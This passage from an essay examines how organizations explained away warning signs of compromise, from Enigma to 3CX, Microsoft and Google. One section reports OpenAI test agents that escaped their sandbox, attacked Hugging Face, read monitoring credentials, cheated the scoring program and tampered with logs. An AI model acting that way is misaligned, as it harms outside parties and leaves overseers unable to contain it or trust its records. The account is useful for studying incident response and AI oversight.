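Galea's first reaction was therefore a reasonable guess about what was most likely. But the alarm had raised the probability of malicious code a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A malicious update for 600,000 organizations could easily do damage worth more than a thousand times the cost of a few days of proper investigation, so even an alert that was probably false was worth investigating.

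### Many complaints, or a second detector

A single faulty rule could explain a hundred complaints from users of one security product, because a rule that wrongly flags an application on one computer will flag it on every other computer with the same software. The second complaint shows that the first customer's computer was not to blame, but further complaints add very little evidence.

A different product with its own rules adds much more. By Bayes' rule, each independent alarm from a detector as good as the one above multiplies the odds by 99:

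| Independent detectors that flag the application | Probability that it is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

Real products are not fully independent, because security companies share information about suspicious files and an internet phone application may do unusual things that trigger several products at once. If a second product would repeat the first one's false alarm one time in five, two alarms would raise the probability to only about 1 in 200, which is still five times as high as after one alarm.

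Several products seem to have flagged the application before 29 March. A social media post reproduced in Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) lists products from CrowdStrike, ESET, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, which promotes the company's product, claims that the product had been blocking the update for days. The company's researchers needed almost a day to work out why, and some customers overrode the block.

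It is unclear when 3CX's staff learned that more than one product was involved. If they knew that week, it should have worried them more than all the complaints about SentinelOne.

The clean result from VirusTotal meant little, though it must have looked like dozens of independent detectors agreeing that the application was safe. Antivirus engines that scan a file are best at recognizing malware they already know, and this malware was new. SentinelOne had reacted to what the application did when it ran. The second VirusTotal scan mostly repeated the first, although the engines might have been updated in between. Apple had also checked the Mac version for malware and found none, but that result meant little too, like the DNC's empty searches of its firewall logs.

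3CX would have learned more by asking SentinelOne exactly what the application had done, because only 3CX's developers knew whether it was supposed to behave that way. The forum moderators instead left the question to customers.

### How 3CX handles alerts now

3CX later admitted that its alert handling had "needed significant improvement". It opened a forum for alerts that staff monitored around the clock, and promised to escalate cases internally. The company said that it planned to rebuild its network around an isolated system for building software, and that it had set up a department for network operations and security. Mandiant examined 3CX's products between November 2023 and September 2024 and found one critical vulnerability and one high-risk issue. 3CX fixed both, and Mandiant checked the fixes.

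But a worried customer's first step is still to contact the antivirus company. In the introduction to its *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* forum, 3CX promises that staff will pass reports to "the company creating the alert".

In *False positive EDR System Alert*, Diniz reported that ESET's product had flagged 3CX's desktop application on a customer's computer. 3CX's staff took more interest than the moderators had in March 2023. They asked which version the customer was running, noticed that the answers did not match the file location in the alert, and asked again. They also wanted to know what ESET thought. They eventually marked the case as a false positive because they had received no update and no similar reports.

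The staff had not found out what caused the alert, though it may well have been false. The forum has only three labels, "Under Review", "False Positive" and "Confirmed", so an alert that nobody can explain will probably be labeled a false positive, which makes the next alert look more harmless than it should. The lack of similar reports was only mildly reassuring, since an attack on a few customers will produce few reports.

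### The State Department's own alarm

In May 2023, hackers began reading email that Microsoft hosted for governments, companies and individuals. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and several sources link to China, got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. They read the email of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

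The State Department noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June. The next day, an analyst saw several alerts from a rule the department had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. The security staff had worked out which programs normally opened the department's mail, and the rule raised an alert when access departed from that pattern.

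These alerts could easily have been false positives, because the activity might have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the alerts only moderately serious, but they contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and worked through a holiday weekend. By Monday they had confirmed that an intruder had read six accounts.

The staff had also checked whose accounts were involved. The intruder had chosen people helping to prepare the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. A harmless software fault would be unlikely to affect just that group, unless its members had all just started using the same new program. The account holders' identities therefore provided evidence that another alert from the same rule would not have.

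A rule written for one organization can also be much more precise than a general product. In the earlier example, if the detector raised false alarms for 0.01% of harmless events instead of 1%, about 1 alarm in 11 would be real, which is as good as two independent ordinary detectors.

### Customers without the log

At the time, Microsoft provided the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The State Department had bought it, but few if any of the other victims had.

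The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but this only captured activity from then on. Microsoft initially reported that the hackers had entered the department's email on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed they had been there by 6 June. The British victims did not have the log either, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

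The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reproduced most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in the log. Most victims did not have the log, so they had no anomaly to explain away. Buying it would not have been enough, though. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analysed the log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to.

### Tokens that Microsoft had not issued

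Microsoft first assumed, reasonably, that the hackers had infected a device or stolen somebody's credentials, since both are common ways into an email account. Based on Microsoft's early advice, the NCSC suspected that the hackers were stealing login tokens from devices, particularly those running Apple's iOS. The NCSC spent its first two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, and found nothing useful.

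A token is a digital pass that Microsoft's identity system issues when somebody signs in. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. A thief who steals a token from a phone has a genuine pass that Microsoft issued to someone else.

On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that its identity system had never issued the hackers' tokens. Somebody had forged them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. A consumer key should not have opened an organization's mailbox, but Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business keys without properly updating the software that told them apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, therefore accepted the forged tokens, and whoever held the key could open almost any mailbox on it.

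Microsoft had been looking for stolen credentials, but this was a broken system. It launched an overnight investigation and by the end of the next day was highly confident that the tokens were forged. It raised the incident to its highest level of urgency. (The Board's chronology has a loose end here, since it says that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, two days before the discovery.)

After Microsoft disabled the key, no legitimate system used it, so any attempt to sign a token with it had to come from the hackers. This helped Microsoft trace what they had done with almost no risk of false positives. Microsoft saw them try to make new tokens and fail. They also began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which was good evidence that they had lost their earlier access.

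Microsoft warned victims by text message, email and pop-up notice, but some took the warnings for spam. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. But a hacker with a forged token does not need a password, and Bacon did not learn that somebody had read his email until the FBI contacted him about a month later. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it could identify, whether or not Microsoft had already done so.

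### The crash dump

Microsoft still had to explain how the hackers had got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key when Microsoft created it and that an adversary had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. It assigned each hypothesis to a team, which had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. The inquiry was much more open than the German navy's in 1941, but Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have settled the question.

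Microsoft published an explanation on 6 September 2023. According to Microsoft, a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. A software fault had allowed the signing key into the snapshot. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less secure network, where hackers could have reached it through an engineer's account they had compromised. Microsoft called this "the most probable mechanism" but admitted that it had no logs showing the theft.

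Evidence supported some of this. Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's account between April and August 2021 and searched for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. But Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, and had established only that the key could have ended up in one.

A detailed story like this can sound more convincing than it is, because every step has to be true. This one has four steps: the key got into a crash dump, the dump reached the less secure network, the hackers had access to it, and they found the key inside. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it (an invented figure), the whole story is only 24% likely. It could still be the best of 46 hypotheses, but customers who read the article had good reason to think Microsoft had found the answer.

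Microsoft realized soon after publication that the article was wrong about the crash dump. It told the Board in November 2023, but did not correct the article publicly until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because a company that does not know how it lost a key cannot be sure that it has fixed the problem. The Board seems right, since customers who thought that the cause was a known accident in 2021 would have underestimated the remaining risk.

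The correction kept part of the theory. Microsoft still thought it most likely that mistakes had let the key out of its secure system and that the hackers had then reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft linked the theft to the 2021 intrusion because that was the only other time it knew of Storm-0558 entering its network. This is weak evidence, since Microsoft could have missed other intrusions.

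When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, whether they had taken other keys, or when they had learned that a consumer key would open business accounts. It thought an insider was unlikely and had found no evidence of one. Microsoft had dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it based this on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days, so the hackers may have started earlier.

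### What Microsoft could have prevented

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand. It stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic warning when a key became too old. If it had kept replacing them, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. Microsoft also had no control to detect tokens its system had not made. The Board found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack.

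These findings do not depend much on hindsight. Hackers whom researchers have linked to the same group had already targeted login systems at Google in 2009 and stolen secret authentication keys from the security company RSA in 2011. The Board found that the other major cloud companies had responded to such attacks by redesigning their systems.

By early July 2023, Microsoft had fixed the flaw that accepted consumer keys, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It also started a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to fix old weaknesses. His opinion carries some weight because he sat on the panel that had criticized Microsoft. But in January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a different group, which the US government links to Russian intelligence, had read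 sensitive corporate email. It later found that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems.

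## Intrusions and leaks at AI developers

An AI developer's most valuable files may be its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers also have other secrets, such as their training methods and data centre designs. In 2023 a hacker copied technical discussions from OpenAI, and Google discovered that one of its engineers had copied documents about its AI data centres. There is no public evidence that anyone took model weights in either case.

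Such thefts leave few signs outside the company. The German navy could see Allied aircraft arriving at its meeting places, but a developer whose rival releases a similar product cannot tell whether the rival stole the idea or came up with it independently. The developer therefore depends mostly on its own logs and staff to detect theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took a week to realize this, although its staff had been investigating the same agents since June.

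### A hacker in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, relies on two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI.

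OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security and did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

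The article does not explain how OpenAI noticed the intrusion or what the executives knew about the hacker. If they had his name and history, they may have had good grounds for their view. A ransom demand or an attempt to sell the material would also have supported it. But "no known ties" means little unless somebody has searched hard for them. For example, suppose one in five hackers who get into such a company works for a government. If investigators would find no foreign ties for 95% of private hackers and for half of the government ones, who try to hide them, then finding no ties would lower the probability of a government hacker only from 20% to about 12%.

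Some evidence could have pointed to a government. The hacker might have used servers or software from an earlier government operation, as the 3CX hackers did, or searched the forum for particular subjects instead of taking whatever he found. A company can check its own logs for such searches, but it usually needs outside help to link servers or software to an earlier operation, as the DNC did. OpenAI missed the check most likely to prove it wrong when it did not tell the FBI.

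Even a correct judgment would have been only partly reassuring. A private hacker can sell what he steals, and if one person working alone could read the forum, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too, perhaps earlier and with less chance of detection.

The executives' decision is easier to defend if the secrets were not very dangerous. The Times saw little evidence in 2024 that existing AI was a significant risk to national security. Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival developer Anthropic, said that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm. But even if existing models posed little risk, design secrets could help a thief build more capable ones later.

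### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarizes his account. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident at the company, he sent it to a couple of board members. He says that he received a formal warning for doing so, and that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason.

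OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him over his security concerns. It also said that it had dealt with the forum breach and told the board about it before he joined. If so, the breach cannot be the incident that came a few weeks after he wrote his memo. Either one of the accounts is wrong, or OpenAI had another serious incident about which the public knows almost nothing.

The memo is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI handled the forum breach. It is more useful for understanding how the company received a warning, though the only detailed account comes from a man with a grievance. If he is right about the reprimand, other employees had a reason to keep their doubts from the board, and the board would have heard mainly from the executives whose judgment was in question. OpenAI later strengthened its oversight, and by July 2024 it had a safety and security committee that included Paul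 Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

### Linwei Ding's notes

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. His work on the software that runs its AI data centres gave him permission to read confidential documents about their chips and networks. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied the material into the notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

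Google logged file transfers and had a system for detecting leaks, but much of what Ding did looked like ordinary work. The Wire China's account of his trial describes him as a diligent note-taker from his first day, and an engineer in his job needed to read design documents. The uploads were a stronger sign than the reading. He moved 129 files on the first day of uploading and nearly 600 within about three months. Google could have compared that with what other engineers on his team sent to personal accounts. Some may well have uploaded a few work files for convenience, but it is unlikely that many uploaded hundreds.

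A month after the first uploads, a Beijing technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China that planned to build a system for running large numbers of AI chips together. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

### The case Google closed

On 2 December 2023, while Ding was in China looking for investors, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. According to The Wire China, some of the 66 files contained information about other employees, so security staff suspected that he was about to take a new job and recruit his colleagues.

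Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

The suspicion that Ding was planning to leave was right, but questioning him was a bad way to test it, because a thief and an honest employee would both have denied having another job and signed the statement. Google's logs, which showed the previous year's uploads, could have distinguished the two. Fuller already had a reason to ask how long Ding had been copying files, even if searching an employee's history for every small violation might be excessive.

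Another clue was in the badge records, which did not show who was holding a badge. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office to make it appear that he was working there. Google had an automatic alert for employees who logged in from one place while their badge was in another, but the indictment's account of the investigation mentions no such alert. Ding may have disguised his login location, although that is speculation.

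The call with Fuller took place at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. Somebody scanned Ding's badge at the office the same day. This proved little by itself, since Ding could have taken the call at home and gone in later, but the camera at the entrance would have shown who scanned the badge.

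Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google received a tip that he had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing in November as the head of his own company. It suspended his access, searched his past activity, and within about a day found the uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Its investigators also watched the camera footage and saw the colleague with his badge. Google had already held almost all of this evidence on 8 December.

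During the three-week delay, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he had already signed the statement that he had deleted everything. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before it.

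TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes Google as saying it "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". This fairly describes what Google did after the tip, but leaves out the inquiry it had already closed.

### Theft without proven espionage

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, partially overturned the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), throwing out all seven espionage counts. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding, during the months he was copying the files, knew or intended that his actions would benefit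 the Chinese government.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the copying a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

It is therefore uncertain whether Ding was a traitor in the sense that Ames was. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone. He could still have passed on a lot from memory. In August 2022 the chairman of the Beijing company asked him to tell its software staff about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He suggested discussing it when he got back. File logs don't record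 conversations, so Google could establish what Ding had copied but not everything he might have disclosed.

### Alerts from a hacking test

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure their full abilities. They could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents began using this server as a message board and to reach the internet. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems.

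No adversary had sent the agents, so this was not espionage, but OpenAI's staff still had to work out from alerts and logs that something on their network was out of control. In late May, an internal team had seen forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The security staff then had several more chances to recognize the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | How it explained this | What it did |
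|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Something was probing many connection points on the research network | ExploitGym agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and somebody had created an unauthorized user on it | An intruder had gained an administrator's control of the server | Rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
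| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI might be one of the affected customers | Asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Accounts connected with the package server were behaving unusually | An ExploitGym test was misbehaving, with no known link to Hugging Face | Stopped the test |
| 20 July | The agents had stored Hugging Face credentials in an outside account | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

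The responders on 27 June found the right cause at the first attempt, as few investigators in earlier cases had, but they were wrong about how much it mattered. Alerts from a hacking test have an obvious innocent explanation, since the test is supposed to produce hacking, and most are probably harmless. But that explanation covers only an agent's attacks on its assigned target, not its use of a shared server to move around the company's network. The responders knew this was happening, and the on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

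The July repairs resembled Nortel's change of passwords. OpenAI removed the means the agents had used, but then restarted the tests without finding out why the agents had been attacking the server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not appreciate its significance. Yet the staff who handled the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, an agent used it to reach the internet again.

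OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July was sensible, but OpenAI was thinking of itself only as a possible victim. By then the company knew that agents in a hacking test had used its server to get around its network. It could also have asked whether any of its own addresses had turned up in the attack. Hugging Face later reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server, although it is unclear whether it had done so by the 17th.

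As at the DNC, a separate intrusion led to the discovery. The alert was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. With more time, they might have interfered with that tool.

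The two companies settled the matter by comparing notes. OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced while dealing with its own break-in. The outside account where the agents had left their files also appeared in both investigations. Either match would have been hard to explain as chance. Neither company could have made the connection so firmly from its own records, just as the American codebreakers needed Allied dispatches to make sense of the German orders about HX 237.

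Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hindsight does affect how the June alert looks, since nobody could have known then that Hugging Face would be the target, but it matters much less for the decision of 7 July. OpenAI had just found that something had taken over a server shared by many research projects, and it could have kept the hacking tests switched off until it knew what was responsible.

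### Misconfiguration as an explanation

The test's misconfiguration explains only part of the episode. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the package server, and the server could fetch material from the internet. Stricter settings would have closed some of the agents' routes out, but others depended on flaws in the server's software that its maker did not know about.

OpenAI had already tested this explanation by accident. In early July it withdrew the shared credentials from new tests and blocked the flaw it had found, but the agents looked for another way out and found one. Misconfiguration accounts only for how they got out, so their continued attempts need another explanation.

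The models' training seems to be part of the answer. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had also trained it during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) therefore describes the security failures and also describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

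Misconfiguration also does not explain why people who had noticed the activity let it continue. OpenAI says the automatic checks on its released products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. That may be true, but the checks would have produced another alert, and staff had already received two in nine days. The tests had continued or resumed after both.

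OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

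If agents can alter the records of their own activity in this way, a log that shows nothing unusual is weaker evidence that nothing unusual happened. An investigator would need a copy that the agents could not reach. Microsoft's investigators lacked some logs, but they had no reason to think that the thieves had rewritten the rest.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to investigate only events between 7 and 13 July, after the two earlier alerts and before the one that led to the discovery. The public account of how OpenAI's staff interpreted those alerts therefore comes from OpenAI. The company disclosed some embarrassing details, including the decision of 27 June, which makes its chronology more credible, but it had an obvious interest in how the story looked.

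METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. To explain this incident fully, they would also have to ask the people who handled the June alert why they thought the test could safely continue.

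## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the table below, the time lost runs from the first clue that the organization examined until it found the cause or stopped using the compromised system. For the Germans, it runs to the end of the war.

| Case | Anomaly | Explanation accepted | True cause | What exposed it | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German army, Enigma | Poles held deciphered messages | A fault, since repaired | Broken system | British admission in 1974 | Over 5 years |
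| German navy, Enigma | Allied forces at U-boat meetings | Radar, direction finding, stolen or betrayed keys | Broken system, helped by captures | British admission in 1974 | Over 3½ years |
| Allies, Naval Cipher No. 3 | U-boat orders followed convoy changes | None at first | Broken system | Match with a convoy dispatch | 104 days |
| SOE, Netherlands | Missing security checks | Careless agents, garbled messages | Captured agents and radios | Two escaped agents | About 18 months |
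| CIA, 1985 | Arrested agents | Howard, careless agents | A traitor, Ames | His bank deposits | Nearly 9 years |
| FBI, 1986 | Arrested agents, failed operations | A traitor at the CIA | Ames, and a traitor at the FBI, Hanssen | A Russian file | 14 years |
| CIA, after 2010 | Arrested agents | Disputed; a traitor suspected | Probably a broken contact system | Tests and later reporting | Up to 3 years |
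| Nortel | Misused passwords | Stolen passwords, since changed | Hidden spying software | Later investigation | About 5 years |
| DNC | FBI warnings | No sign of a breach | Intruders in the network | A second, noisier group | Almost 8 months |
| 3CX | Customers' alerts | False positives | Malware in its own application | Security companies | About a week |
| Microsoft | Odd access to email | Stolen credentials | Tokens forged with a stolen key | Microsoft's own records | 10 days |
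| Google | Uploaded files | An employee's record of his work | Theft by that employee | A tip from a conference | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Probing of its network | A test that could safely continue | Agents breaking out of the test | Another alert, shared records | Over 3 weeks |

The 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum has no row because the company has not published what it noticed.

### What made the wrong explanation convincing

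In the longest failures, investigators explained each clue separately. The German naval staff examined four incidents one at a time, SOE excused each missing security check, and a CIA official found enough mistakes in each lost agent's file to explain the loss. By contrast, the American section that suspected Naval Cipher No. 3 was compromised considered its doubtful cases together.

The alternative explanations were often partly true. Radar did find U-boats, and Howard did betray CIA operations. So besides confirming that such a cause exists, investigators have to count how many of the anomalies it explains, as the CIA did with the agents Howard could have known about. At 3CX, however, the accepted explanation was entirely false.

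German officers were also sure that Enigma could not fail, and CIA officials reportedly thought the same of their contact websites. But the Americans were just as sure of their own cipher machine, and they were right. The DNC made its mistake without that confidence, since its IT director came to doubt his own firewall.

Having the system's owner run the investigation does not by itself explain the failures. Maertens was responsible for the ciphers he cleared, and 3CX's staff judged alerts about their own product. But Microsoft's staff were also investigating their own system, and they took only ten days to discover that somebody was forging tokens for it. Google's investigator had nothing obvious to lose by finding Ding guilty, yet closed the case after one conversation.

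Evidence was usually split between offices. Kempe kept the Polish papers from Fenner, and the Allied dispatches that could have proved the leak in March 1943 were in different files. At Nortel, by contrast, Shields seems to have had the main evidence but, by his account, could not get managers to act on it.

The effort needed to replace the system was a serious obstacle with Enigma and the Allied codebook. 3CX could have withdrawn an update fairly easily, but it still waited a week.

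Some organizations acted against the people who warned them. The British locked up the two agents who had escaped from the Netherlands. Reidy and Aschenbrenner lost their jobs, and both say their warnings were a reason, though OpenAI denies this in Aschenbrenner's case. Microsoft, by contrast, took the State Department's report seriously from the first day.

Adversaries also supplied some of the false explanations. The British flew aircraft over U-boats to suggest that this was how they had found them, and the KGB spread stories about careless agents. Nortel and the DNC also misjudged the evidence, though there is no sign that the intruders planted a false explanation in either case.

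A mechanism that appears in many failures did not necessarily cause them. The Allies also had scattered files and an expensive codebook, yet they proved their case within three months of the first memorandum by pooling the clues and finding details that rival explanations could hardly account for. This suggests that how an organization handles clues matters more than the obstacles it faces, though one success is weak evidence, and the Allies had the unusual advantage of reading the enemy's orders.

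### Experiments on bias and warnings

Psychologists have reproduced some of these habits in the laboratory. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. Many tried only sets that matched their own guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "rising by two", and so never found out that the rule allowed any rising numbers. Only six (21%) got the rule right the first time they announced one. The tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes is called *confirmation bias*.

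In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, and both said their views had grown stronger. It is less certain that their views grew stronger than that their ratings were biased, because the evidence for the change is people's own reports of it.

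A wish can have a similar effect, known as *motivated reasoning*. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Ditto and Lopez, 1992), people tested their saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Those told that this meant an enzyme deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to test again, than those told that it meant good health.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real warnings. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. Perhaps one in 1,000 security alerts is real, so someone who treated them the same way would ignore nearly all of them, however much damage a real attack could do.

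The alarm experiment probably applies best to organizations, because its participants did much the same job as a person watching security alerts. The other experiments tested individuals for a short time, with little at stake and no colleagues to argue with. An organization has dissenters who may correct an error, but it also has managers who can overrule them and people whose careers depend on the answer. The experiments make it plausible that Maertens judged evidence against Enigma more harshly than evidence for it, but they cannot show how much this contributed to his conclusion compared with his position or the Allies' cover stories.

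### James Angleton's hunt for a mole

An organization can also search for a compromise that does not exist. James Angleton headed the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974 and had good reason to look for a *mole*, a traitor inside an intelligence service. Western services had been losing agents and uncovering spies in their own ranks, and in 1963 his former friend Kim Philby, of MI6, defected to the Soviet Union. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009), who was the CIA's chief historian, thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the KGB had got into the CIA too.

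Angleton relied on a single KGB defector, Anatoli Golitsyn, whose claims grew more far-fetched over time. A declassified CIA history records that Golitsyn brought several dozen leads about American citizens, including some who supposedly worked for the agency. One lead was that the mole's name began with K. If 4% of 5,000 employees had such names, the clue would leave 200 suspects, at least 199 of them innocent.

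Peter Karlow, a decorated war veteran, became the main suspect, and Angleton forced him out in 1963. Karlow was innocent. According to Deseret News' *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering*, he secretly received compensation in 1989.

Yuri Nosenko, a second KGB defector, contradicted Golitsyn. Angleton and his allies suspected that the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit Golitsyn. This was possible, since the KGB did spread false stories, but no evidence can count against a theory if its believers treat every contradiction as a deception. The German navy had kept its faith in Enigma in a similar way, by dismissing rumours of broken codes as Allied propaganda.

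Sources disagree about how many people the hunt harmed. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Cryptonym* page counts 14 officers whom Angleton's staff investigated closely, without finding a spy. The journalist David Wise, whose book the Deseret News article describes, put the number of damaged or destroyed careers at more than 120. His figure presumably includes people who lost promotions or postings because they were under suspicion. In Canada, the police security service dismissed Leslie James Bennett in 1972 after Angleton encouraged it to consult Golitsyn. Bennett had passed his polygraph tests, and *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Cram, 1993) finds that there was no substantial evidence against him.

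A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1992) says that Angleton's mole hunt virtually halted the CIA's operations against the Soviet Union. Robarge does not accept that Angleton demonstrably shut them down for years. According to the commentary, suspicion also reached the hunters themselves when Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, concluded that his chief was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

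The hunt did not protect the CIA well. Golitsyn had also described an agent called "Sasha", who was real but, in Robarge's view, did less harm than the search for him. Cram names two other spies who penetrated the agency in Angleton's time. One worked for Czech intelligence, which passed his material to the KGB, and the other for China. Angleton concentrated on the Soviet services and, according to Robarge, largely ignored the Czechs and the Chinese.

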